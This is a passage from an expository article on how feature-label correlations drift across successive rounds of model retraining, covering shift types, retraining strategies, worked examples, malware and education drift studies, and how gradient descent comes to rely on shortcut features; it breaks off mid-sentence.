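# Changing correlations between features and labels across successive rounds of training

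## Features, labels and repeated retraining

A supervised machine learning model learns from examples to predict a label from an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Organisations that depend on such models usually retrain them repeatedly, sometimes for years, collecting new data and replacing the old model each time. The world that produces the data changes in the meantime. A word that marked out spam one year may appear mostly in legitimate email two years later, and a filter that still relies on it will discard the wrong messages. Correlation drift occurs when, from one round of training to the next, a property of the input becomes more or less strongly associated with a label, or becomes associated with the opposite label.

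### Training on one distribution

In this section, X is the input and Y is the label. A feature is a property of X that a model can detect and use to predict Y, such as whether an email contains a particular word. Engineers sometimes choose the features by hand. A neural network learns its own features from raw pixels or text, which makes it harder to know which features the network uses. The examples in a dataset come from a probability distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. Datasets from different years or countries generally come from different distributions, even when the task is nominally the same.

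*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network can reach a low error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. The correlation between background and animal can also vary in strength. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. The animal's shape is a core feature, which means its relation to the label is the same in every round considered. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in some rounds but not all. (Many papers write "spurious" instead of "shortcut".) Both terms are relative to a list of rounds. A feature whose relation to the label stays the same for four rounds is core for those four,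 but that relation might change in the fifth.

The network takes up the background because of what training optimises. A loss function gives each prediction a number, larger for worse predictions. For a model f and n training examples, the empirical risk is the average loss:

(1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that minimises this average. The average stands in for the true risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute from a finite sample. The formula makes no distinction between shapes and backgrounds, so a feature matters only by how much it lowers the average on the data at hand.

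A round is one cycle of collecting data, training and deploying, and round t has its own distribution Pₜ(X,Y). Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, list finance, online advertising, recommendation and fraud detection among the fields where developers must constantly update a model in use. Some teams retrain on a calendar. Others retrain when a monitoring tool detects a change in the data, which Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) call informed retraining in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*. Either way, the model lags behind its data. The old model keeps serving predictions while its successor is trained and deployed, as Dasari (2026) stresses in *When to Retrain*. In Dasari's simulations, where models were frozen between retrainings, retraining on a fixed calendar beat retraining when an alarm went off, for both kinds of alarm tested, if the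 drift was sudden or gradual. The alarms did better only when the data alternated between two states.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the full input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the usual kinds of shift as cases where one factor of the joint distribution of X and Y changes while the other stays fixed.

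Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The images look different, but a drawing of a cat should still be labeled "cat". Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while producing the same symptoms. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. The textbook's examples include the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

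These types of shift overlap. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), by Bayes' rule, since a patient with a cough is more likely to have a disease when the disease is common. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats covariate shift and label shift as special cases of one family, in which the ratio of the new distribution to the old is a product h(X)·g(Y). Any sequence of covariate and label shifts also belongs to this family.

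Researchers use "concept drift" even more loosely. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues apply it to any change in the data over time, while Dasari applies it only to a change in P(Y|X). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* also requires P(X) to stay fixed. For retraining, the useful definition of concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes, because the inputs rarely stay fixed while the labels change.

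### Four ways to retrain

When new data arrives, the developer has to decide which data to train on and which weights (the model's adjustable numbers) to start from. Four combinations of these choices matter for what follows.

The developer can start from fresh random weights and train on the newest data only, which Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues call the sliding-window approach, or on all the data so far, the full-history approach. They compared the two on models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs, and found that training on the newest data alone used up to 25% less energy. However, the new model can't learn from anything that appears only in earlier rounds.

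A warm start begins from the previous round's weights and continues training on new data. This can save computation, but it has often produced less accurate models. Ash and Adams trained an image classifier on a random half of a dataset and then on the whole of it. The warm-started network reached 51.7% accuracy on unseen images, against 56.2% for one trained from scratch on the full dataset. Both halves came from the same distribution, so drift cannot explain the gap. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, lost little accuracy from the warm start (39.6% against 40.5%). *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) still describes networks trained in increments as often generalising worse than networks trained from scratch, and proposes adjusting the old weights before each new round.

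The remaining option is a warm start with replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier rounds into the current training data. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes replay as simple, widely used and often effective for language models that keep training on new text. The developer has to choose the mixture. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) gives a share αₜ of round t's training to new data and divides the rest equally among the earlier rounds. With αₜ = 1/t, every round so far gets the same share, while αₜ = 1/2 always gives half to the newest round.

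Their experiment is the largest of its kind among those discussed here, with 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024 and language models of up to 3 billion parameters. (For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word or piece of a word.) Models trained from warm starts without replay became worse at predicting text from older months. On general web pages, replay at αₜ = 1/2, together with update steps that shrank over the months, roughly matched a series of models that the team retrained from scratch about every two years, and it took 2.6 times less computation. Replay made predictions worse on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on the documentation of PyTorch, a young and fast-changing software library, but it helped on mathematics questions and the older library NumPy. One would expect such a split, because replay brings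 back old correlations whether or not they still hold.

### A core feature and a shortcut over four rounds

In a small example, we can calculate which features training rewards in each round. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two features, C and S, also take the values +1 and −1. The core feature C agrees with the label 80% of the time in every round. The shortcut S agrees with it 95% of the time in round 1, 85% in round 2, 50% in round 3 and 10% in round 4. Among examples with the same label, C and S are independent.

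The design follows the "two-bit environments" in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), where one bit predicts the label with fixed reliability and the other with varying reliability. These environments simplify a task from Arjovsky and colleagues, who coloured handwritten digits red or green so that the correlation between colour and label in training was reversed in the test.

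Let p be the probability that a feature agrees with the label. Both variables average zero and have variance one, so their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which gives

correlation = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

For C this is 0.6 in every round. For S it runs 0.9, 0.7, 0 and −0.8.

The best way to combine the features takes one more step. Suppose S = +1. Before anyone looks at S, the two labels are equally likely. The label +1 produces S = +1 with probability p, and the label −1 produces it with probability 1 − p, so the odds in favour of +1 become p/(1 − p). If S = −1, the odds turn upside down. Independence given the label means that the odds from C and from S multiply, and their logarithms therefore add:

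log-odds of Y = +1 is w_C·C + w_S·S, where each weight w = log(p/(1 − p)).

The best predictor outputs +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give a short proof that no rule makes fewer errors, for any number of independent voters. They credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. With unlimited data and the logistic loss, empirical risk minimisation has exactly these weights as its solution, though a training run may not reach it.

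| Training data | S agrees with label | Correlation of S | Weight of S | Weight of C | Best predictor follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95% | 0.9 | 2.94 | 1.39 | S |
| Round 2 | 85% | 0.7 | 1.73 | 1.39 | S |
| Round 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | C |
| Round 4 | 10% | −0.8 | −2.20 | 1.39 | the reverse of S |
| All four, pooled equally | 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 | 1.39 | C |

With only two features, the one with the larger weight in absolute value determines every prediction. In round 1 that is S, so C affects only the confidence. When S and C are both +1, the probability of the label +1 is about 99%, and when S is +1 but C is −1, it is 83%. By round 4, S is wrong nine times in ten, which makes it very informative if the model reverses it. A model that relied on C alone would be 80% accurate in every round, while one that kept following S as it did in round 1 would be only 10% accurate in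 round 4.

This drift is a concept shift because P(Y | X) changes. An input with C = +1 and S = −1 has the label +1 with probability 17% in round 1 and 97% in round 4. P(Y) stays constant, but P(X) changes because C and S take the same value in 77% of inputs in round 1 and 26% in round 4, although each feature on its own is always +1 half the time. No chain of covariate and label shifts could produce this drift. Such a chain would multiply the probability of each combination of X and Y by a factor of the form h(X)·g(Y). Between rounds 1 and 4, cases where S and the label match become 9.5 times rarer, and cases where they differ become 18 times more common. So g would have to be larger for −1 than for +1 when S = +1, and the other way round when S = −1, which is impossible because g depends only on the label.

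A correlation can also drift without concept shift, that is, without a change in P(Y|X). *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) contains several versions of the coloured digits in which the share of green among digits with one of the two labels goes from 90% to 80% to 10% across datasets. P(Y|X) changes in some versions but stays fixed in another, because there the digit alone determines the label and only the selection of coloured images differs between datasets.

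Because C behaves identically in every round, C and S remain independent given the label after pooling. The same formula therefore applies to the pooled row of the table, with S's average agreement of (95 + 85 + 50 + 10)/4 = 60%. The reversal in round 4 offsets much of S's earlier agreement with the label, so the best predictor follows C. But this depends on which rounds are pooled. With only rounds 1 and 2, S has an agreement of 90% and a weight of 2.20, and the best predictor follows S. Kamath and colleagues worked through a similar case, pooling two datasets in which the steady bit was wrong 25% of the time and the changeable bit was wrong 10% and 20% of the time. The resulting predictor followed the changeable bit and was wrong 90% of the time when that bit's relation to the label flipped. More data from rounds in which the shortcut worked would not have prevented this error.

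The four ways to retrain therefore give different results in round 4. Fresh training on the newest data favours the reverse of S, while fresh training on all the data favours C. A warm start on the newest data has the same best predictor as fresh training on that data, but starts from the weights learned in earlier rounds. With replay, the best predictor depends on the mix of old and new data. If half the examples come from round 4 and the rest equally from rounds 1 to 3, S agrees with the label 43% of the time, its weight is −0.27, and the best predictor follows C.

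## What counts as drift in a feature's correlation with the label

In the four-round example, the shortcut S had a correlation with the label of 0.9 in round 1, −0.8 in round 4 and 0.2 over all four rounds pooled. Whether S predicts the label therefore depends on the data used. In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) uses this dependence to classify features for models that learn a sequence of tasks. A task here is one state of the data distribution, so it corresponds to a round.

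### Four kinds of feature

Lesort works with features that an input either has or lacks. Write c(D, z, y) for the correlation, in dataset D, between having feature z and belonging to class y. The feature is discriminative for class y in D if

c(D, z, y) ≫ c(D, z, y′) for every other class y′,

that is, if it goes with y much more strongly than with any other class. Checking this condition on the current task, on the whole sequence of tasks and on the test data gives four kinds of feature.

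| Kind of feature | Discriminative in the current task | In the whole sequence | In the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | yes | yes |
| Spurious | yes | yes | no |
| Local | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Local spurious | yes | no | no |

(The formula that Lesort prints for local spurious features lacks a negation. It requires the feature to stay discriminative against some class in the whole sequence, while the text and the table require it to fail.)

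Suppose a model has to tell cars from bikes, and every car in its current training photographs is red and every bike white. Colour is a spurious feature if this pattern holds throughout the training sequence but not in the test photographs. It is a local spurious feature if the pattern holds only in the current task and later tasks include cars and bikes in other colours. Training on more tasks solves only the second problem. Midway through the sequence, we can say only that a feature works locally, because the data that would show whether it works more widely do not exist yet.

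S can be spurious or local spurious, depending on which rounds the training data cover. If training covers rounds 1 and 2 and the test data come from round 4, S is spurious because its correlation is 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test. If training covers all four rounds, the pooled correlation is only 0.2, and S is local spurious provided that 0.2 is too weak to count. The definition uses ≫ without giving a number, so anyone who applies it to data has to pick a threshold.

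The definition also ties a feature to a class. In round 4, S = +1 is discriminative for the label −1. A feature can stop being discriminative when new classes arrive, even if the old ones haven't changed. Wheels distinguish cars from cats, but they no longer identify cars once the data includes trucks. Lesort adds that colour may be noise for some classes and informative for others, in which case a model that learned to ignore colour altogether would lose accuracy.

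### Drift that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged

Lesort attributes spurious features to a covariate shift between training and test data. This explanation fits some cases of correlation drift, but not the four-round example, where P(Y|X) changes. A small alteration to the example would make it fit.

Let C always equal the label, and let S agree with the label 95% of the time in round 1 and 10% of the time in round 4, as before. The correlation of S with the label still goes from 0.9 to −0.8. But C now determines the label, as the digit did in one version of the coloured digits, so only P(X) changes, which makes this covariate shift. C and S match in 95% of inputs in round 1 and in 10% in round 4.

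Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe the same situation with photographs of birds. In training, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In the test, the background says little about the bird. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so the change lies in the proportions of the four combinations of bird and background. Their formal definition has two parts:

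- some feature Z has a P(Y|Z) that differs between at least two environments (their word for distributions);
- another feature C has the same P(Y|C) in all of them, and predicts the label about as well as the full input does.

The second part of Liu and colleagues' definition is strict enough to exclude the original four-round example, where C alone errs 20% of the time and the best predictor in round 1 errs only 5% of the time. The definition covers cases in which giving up the shortcut barely reduces accuracy. It leaves out cases with a larger drop, which are arguably the ones where a developer would hesitate to give the shortcut up.

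Whether a drift counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on which variables someone chose to collect. If we delete the column that records C from the altered example, S becomes the full input. The probability that the label matches S falls from 95% to 10%, so the same change in the world is now a concept shift.

### Redundant, rare and causal features

A feature can correlate with the label and still add nothing to the best predictor. The earlier feature C agrees with the label 80% of the time. Suppose a feature D copies C correctly 90% of the time and makes its copying errors at random, regardless of the label. D's correlation with the label is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, but D adds no information once C is known, so its weight in the best predictor is zero. If the copying deteriorates until D matches C only half the time, D's correlation with the label drops to 0 and the best predictor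 doesn't change. A table of correlations would show a large drift, but that drift would hurt only a model that had relied on D instead of C.

Conversely, the rule that determines the label can change without changing any feature's correlation with the label. Let A and B be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product. Each feature has zero correlation with the label, but together they determine it. If the rule changes to minus the product, every label reverses while both correlations stay at zero. Any measure that considers features one at a time will miss this change, including the measures in the two malware studies and the shift score described below.

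Then there are good features that are sometimes absent. Lesort distinguishes fully observable data, where the good features are present in every task, from partially observable data, where they are not. With fully observable data, a model can safely ignore any feature that does not last. With partially observable data, a feature that disappears may be a shortcut or a good one. (Lesort produced such data by showing only some of the original image classes in each task.)

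A feature's correlation with the label depends partly on how common the feature is, so it can change even when what the feature indicates about the label does not. Suppose half the images show vehicles, and only vehicles have visible wheels. If wheels are visible in half of the vehicle images, the correlation between wheels and vehicles is 0.58. If they are visible in a tenth, it is 0.23, and if no image in the round shows a wheel, it is undefined. Yet whenever a wheel is visible, the image shows a vehicle. Label shift alone, a change in how common the classes are, can also make a feature look weaker. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time in each class has a correlation of 0.9 when the classes are equally common, but 0.67 when one class shrinks to 5% of the data.

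The last difficulty is that core features are not always causes of the label. Liu and colleagues describe a spurious correlation as a non-causal one that changes between training and test, but a cause's correlation with the label can change too. A model might fill in missing exam results from student records. Half the students attend the lectures and, because the exam is graded on a curve, half pass. Attendance helps students pass, and in the first year it agrees with the result 90% of the time. Then the lectures go online and agreement falls to 60%, so the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Enrolment in the follow-on course, a consequence of passing, agrees with the result 90% of the time in both years, so its correlation stays at 0.8. Enrolment is therefore the core feature for these two rounds.

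*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) represents the source of the data as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. It defines drift as a change in this model. Some changes alter only P(X), while others, such as those involving the target or a confounder (a common cause of two variables), alter P(Y|X).

The same framework separates two kinds of slow drift. In incremental drift the equations change a little at each step, and in gradual drift an old and a new model coexist, each producing some of the examples. Halfway through a gradual change from round 1 to round 4 of the four-round example, S agrees with the label in 52.5% of cases, a correlation of 0.05. An incremental drift that passes through 52.5% gives the same data on S and the label. The difference matters if another feature, such as the country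 of origin, shows which examples follow the old model, because under gradual drift S is still highly informative within each group, with correlations of opposite sign.

### Associations that persist in malware data

Malware detection is a natural place to measure drift, because attackers keep rewriting their programs and the samples carry dates. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compare each feature's association with the classes in the training data with its association in the next batch. For each feature they compute the AUC, the probability that a random malicious program has a higher value of the feature than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The feature gets the indicator a = +1 if it goes with malware, −1 if it goes with harmless software, and 0 if the association is not statistically significant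 at the 5% level. The stability score for a batch is then

β = (share of features with the same non-zero a in both datasets) − (share whose a differs between them).

Features with a = 0 in both datasets add nothing to either share.

Minnei and colleagues ran this on two collections. EMBER contains 1.5 million Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, arranged by month and described by 2,381 features. ELSA contains Android apps described by 10,000 features, with one harmful app for every nine harmless ones. Its test set has 137,500 apps from January 2020 to June 2022, in ten quarterly batches. The researchers compared β with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Across several retraining policies combined, the correlation between β and F1 was 0.721 on EMBER and 0.579 on ELSA.

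Not retraining lowered F1 by a large amount on Windows and a moderate amount on Android. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that never got new data had an average F1 of 66.3 on EMBER, the Windows dataset, against 91.4 for one retrained on every new batch with full labels. On ELSA, the Android dataset, the figures were 78.1 and 86.1. Drift does not explain all of the Windows gap. The detector without updates was trained on only the first month of data, so the retrained one also had far more examples. EMBER also joins two releases that used different sampling methods, which creates a jump at the turn of the year that malware authors did not cause.

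Expert labels mattered more than the amount of data. When an algorithm picked 10% of each batch for experts to label, the Windows detector scored 90.3, nearly as high as with full labelling. When the detector labelled new samples itself, it scored at best 60.3 with 10% of the batch, lower than the 66.3 it scored with no retraining. This would be expected if the correlations had changed, because the model guesses the labels of new programs from the old correlations.

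β has clear gaps as a measure of correlation drift. It is a net score, so 60% persisting and 20% changing gives the same 0.4 as 40% persisting and none changing. A feature that fades to insignificance lowers β as much as one that reverses, although the four-round example shows that the two affect a model in use very differently. β also does not account for the strength of a correlation, so a feature whose AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as fully stable if it remains significant.

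With more training data, more associations pass the significance test, which can raise β even if nothing in the world has changed. More labelled data also improve a policy's detector, so some of the correlation between β and F1 across policies may reflect the size of the training sets.

### Stable features in detectors that decline

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, look at how often a feature occurs. For features that an app either has or lacks, the active ratio r is the share of apps that have it. With S₀ for the training data and Sₜ for the data of a later period, they define:

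- a stable feature: |r(Sₜ) − r(S₀)| ≤ ε in every later period;
- a discriminative feature: the active ratios of two classes differ by at least δ;
- a temporally invariant feature: one that is stable and, in every period, has active ratios in malicious and harmless apps that differ by at least δ.

The thresholds ε and δ are free choices. Zheng and colleagues collected 110,723 harmless and 20,790 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2021, trained a neural network to detect malware on those from 2014, and divided the rest into 30 periods of equal size. They followed the ten features whose active ratios differed most between the two classes in training. The active ratios of these features stayed steady over the years, while the detector's F1 fell consistently. They also estimated which features the detector relied on, and concluded that these were different features, whose usefulness fluctuated.

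In their code samples, a 2014 version of Airpush, a family of apps that push unwanted advertisements, used a timer to show a notice every 24 hours. Android 8.0 restricted background activity, and a later version of Airpush used a different mechanism to wake the phone. Both versions fetch advertisements from a web address through the same programming interface. For a detector, the combination of downloading and notifying is closer to a core feature than the timer, which is a shortcut.

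Under these definitions, however, a feature can qualify as temporally invariant even if its correlation with malware reverses. Suppose half of all apps are malicious, and a feature is active in 60% of the malicious apps and 20% of the harmless ones. Later the percentages swap. The overall active ratio is 40% both times and the absolute difference is 0.4 both times, so the feature can still qualify, although its correlation with malware has gone from 0.41 to −0.41. A change in class balance can also make a reliable feature look unstable. If a feature stays active in 80% of malicious apps and 10% of harmless ones, its overall active ratio rises from 17% to 31% when the share of malware rises from 10% to 30%. The finding about the top ten features also does not show that those ten would suffice for a good detector, since features chosen one at a time may largely duplicate each other.

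Zheng and colleagues' remedy, which gives the paper its title, splits the training data into windows by date. In a first stage, the network learns to classify within each window, and an additional loss gives each class several reference points, so that different malware families can form separate clusters. The second stage adds a penalty. For each window e, they multiply the network's output by a number sₑ, set to 1, and penalise the squared gradient of that window's loss with respect to sₑ:

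penalty = average over windows of ‖∇ loss in window e, with respect to sₑ, at sₑ = 1‖².

A gradient of zero means that making all outputs slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss in that window. The penalty, adapted from invariant risk minimisation, therefore favours features for which the same output scale works at all dates. In tests on apps from 2015 to June 2025, the method slowed the detectors' decline, particularly early in deployment. However, all the training windows lie within 2014, so the penalty does not discourage reliance on a correlation that held steady throughout that year, even if it changes later.

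### A shift score from rank correlations

A more direct measure compares the correlation itself in two datasets. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift score as the absolute change in the Spearman correlation between feature and label. Spearman correlation is ordinary correlation applied to ranks, so it registers any steadily rising or falling relationship. The data come from experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that cuts chosen RNA molecules in cells. The feature is the abundance of each of 251,955 RNA transcripts, and the label is an indirect estimate of how strongly each one responded.

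| Data | Spearman correlation of abundance with label |
|---|---|
| Cell line K562, day 2 | −0.282 |
| Cell line HEK293FT, day 2 | −0.468 |
| Cell line HEK293FT, day 7 | −0.001 |

The shift score is 0.186 between the two cell lines and 0.468 between day 2 and day 7. Predictions also worsened more across days than across cell lines. For a linear model trained and tested on HEK293FT at day 2, the rank correlation between predictions and labels was 0.442. Training on the other cell line gave 0.399, and testing the day-2 model on day 7 gave 0.008.

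The evidence that this example generalizes is weak. Over six pairs of datasets, the correlation between shift score and performance was −0.239 for the linear model and −0.478 for a random forest. With six pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The way the label is constructed can also affect its correlation with a feature. Shoeibi and colleagues subtracted the day-2 response from the day-7 response, and a difference tends to correlate negatively with the value subtracted. If values on the two days vary equally and correlate at 0.56, the difference has a correlation of −0.47 with day 2 by arithmetic alone. The same calculation gives +0.47 for day 7, where they found no correlation, so it cannot fully explain their results.

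Only part of the pattern survived when they reran the experiment with labels from a separate set of transcripts, though they report that it held. The linear model's rank correlation was 0.205 within the same cell line and day, 0.064 over time and −0.205 between cell lines. Transfer between cell lines, which had looked robust, was now the worst of the three. The score also has the weakness of all single-feature measures, and taking absolute values hides whether a correlation faded or reversed.

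### How often P(Y|X) changes in real data, and at what cost

*HALTT* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers were much less accurate on text far from their training period. *ParsHate* (2026) finds the same for Persian posts from 2013 to 2022. Models trained on recent posts performed poorly on early ones, and training on all years gave steadier results. For language models, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that loss grows smoothly with the number of years between training and test text, and grows faster when the test text is newer than the training text.

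The size of the loss varies widely. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract attention fell from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks without retraining. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a lower value suggests that some of the classifier's signals reversed rather than just faded.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared many kinds of network on three tasks. One was to predict pupils' sex from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The best convolutional networks were about 93% accurate on the period they had trained on and lost almost 14 points on later years, while a simple network with no built-in assumptions about image structure started at 69% and lost 7 points. When the task was to predict the subject categories of scientific papers, the networks they trained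 lost only about 3 points of AUC. They suggest that the cues that best separate the classes within a period, such as details of appearance, also change the most. A strong shortcut would behave this way, but their study doesn't isolate the cues.

None of these losses establishes a concept shift. Covariate shift can lower accuracy when a model has learned some regions of the input badly, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy and F1 change with the class balance even if the classifier and each class's features stay the same. Sometimes only one class changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tracked detectors of AI-written text trained on 2010 data. Their scores for human writing worsened steadily up to 2020, while their scores for AI-written text barely changed. In that case, a feature's correlation with the label drifts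 because the way people write has changed.

Stable feature importance is not good evidence of stable correlations either. *CredWise* (2026) reports that a credit-risk model's ranking of features was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9959, although the distribution of at least one important input had shifted considerably. The ranking uses SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its features. For a fixed model, these values depend on the inputs, not the labels, so reversing every borrower's outcome would not change them.

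Rankings that developers recompute at each retraining are more informative. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (2026) found that, in three large recommendation models, importance scores for the top 100 features had rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 when measured one month apart and 0.67 to 0.81 when measured two months apart. Between 20% and 34% of the top 100 had changed after two months.

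Fewer studies try to separate the types of shift, and their findings differ by field. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tested a classifier of toxic comments and traced its loss of accuracy to covariate shift. It found no evidence of a change in P(Y|X) (p = 0.83). The affected comments dealt more with politics, race and identity. However, the paper compared groups of comments, not years.

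*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data and attributes them to missing variables, such as the deleted column in the earlier example, and hidden confounders. It argues that changes in P(X) dominate in images because people label images consistently. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes the same claim about tabular data. However, the first paper's evidence comes from 7,650 pairs of places, and differences between places may not resemble changes from one year to another.

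*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies eight tasks on business records and finds covariate shift in all of them and concept shift in four. But accuracy rose in all four tasks with concept shift, by 7.6% to 63.4%, while the paper classifies the one task with a marked fall (8.7%) as mainly covariate shift. Accuracy can rise because the test set has more examples of the common classes, so the count of four is weak evidence of how often P(Y|X) changes.

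The most careful study of drift over time is *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in one US state between 2010 and 2021. Its models predict whether a student will return for a second year. They are always tested on data from 2021, while the training data are extended to include earlier and earlier years. Adding older data improved accuracy slightly at some colleges and made no difference at some, while at others accuracy first rose and then fell.

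Yao and colleagues measure concept shift by estimating P(Y|X) for each student from the outcomes of the most similar students, once in the training years and once in 2021, and computing the divergence between the two sets of estimates. Because a change in P(X) also changes which students are most similar, they subtract the part of the divergence that covariate shift predicts. This correction probably also removes some genuine concept shift, since both kinds of shift tend to grow as the training data go further back.

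Concept shift had no statistically significant effect on AUC across all the colleges and training periods. It did have a significant effect in the third of cases with the most training data, with a coefficient of −0.54 (p = .003). This means that when the covariate-shift score is zero, an increase of 0.1 in the concept-shift score goes with a drop of about 0.05 in AUC. The interaction between the two shifts was positive, so concept shift lowered AUC less where covariate shift was larger. Yao and colleagues interpret the interaction as the shifts compounding each other, but in their simulations accuracy also fell less under both shifts together than under concept shift alone.

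The gap in AUC between student groups defined by sex and ethnicity was wider where concept shift differed more between those groups (p = .002). Differences in covariate shift showed no such relation.

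## How training chooses between features within one round

In round 1 of the two-feature example, the best predictor follows the shortcut because the shortcut agrees with the label more often than the core feature does. This doesn't explain why networks also rely on shortcuts when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. For example, an animal's shape determines whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, yet networks still use the background. We have to follow training from its first step to explain this, because the features that lower the loss first are not always the ones that lower it most.

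### The first step

Take a linear model that outputs the score f = w_C·C + w_S·S and predicts the sign of f. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−Y·f)), and its derivative with respect to w_S is

−Y·S·σ(−Y·f), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If both weights start at zero, then f = 0 and σ = ½ for every example. The average gradient for w_S is therefore −½ times the average of Y·S, which is the correlation of S with the label. Gradient descent moves each weight opposite to its gradient, so the first step gives each feature a weight proportional to its correlation with the label. In round 1, the weights become 0.9 for S and 0.6 for C, each times half the learning rate (the size of the step).

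At this point, a feature's weight depends only on its own correlation with the label and its scale. The feature D from earlier, a copy of C with random errors, gets 0.48 although the best predictor gives it no weight. If S took the values +2 and −2, its first weight would double and its contribution to the score would quadruple. As training continues in round 1, the weights approach 2.94 for S and 1.39 for C, so the ratio of S's weight to C's grows from 1.5 to 2.1.

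Now let C always equal the label, while S still agrees with it 95% of the time. The first step gives C a weight of 1.0 and S a weight of 0.9, in the same units. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed what happens next. They used the exponential loss e^(−Y·f), which behaves much like the logistic loss and is easier to solve. Let p be the probability that S agrees with the label, and let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by a very small learning rate. With only these two features, the weights at time t satisfy

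w_C + w_S = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_C − w_S = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

| Training time t | Weight of C | Weight of S | S relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.82 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The weight of S levels off at ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.47, and does not fall afterwards. S becomes less important relative to C only because the weight of C keeps growing, and that growth slows as the model classifies the training examples better and the gradients shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for a wider class of linear problems, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the weight of C falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and that it falls more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label. They call this a statistical skew. If p is 50%, S gets no weight.

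The model in the table still classifies every combination of C and S correctly, because C always has the larger weight. The weight on S does harm once the inputs change. At t = 100, for example, an S three times its usual size would outweigh C.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the same researchers built a control dataset containing each image twice, once with the shortcut agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then made a second dataset by duplicating the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one, so the two datasets contained the same images in different proportions. Networks trained on the second dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than those trained on the control, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

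### When ignoring the shortcut takes larger weights

The effect of a statistical skew fades with enough training, though very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a geometric skew, whose effect does not fade. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights for which Y·f is at least 1 on every training example. This classifier gives S no weight in the example above, but it does give S weight when the core feature is clearer in some examples than in others.

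Suppose C equals the label for a clearly visible animal but only 0.2 times the label for an ambiguous one. Thousands of training photographs have the usual background, and a few of them show ambiguous animals. Only a handful have the unusual background, and all of these happen to show clear animals. The classifier must then satisfy

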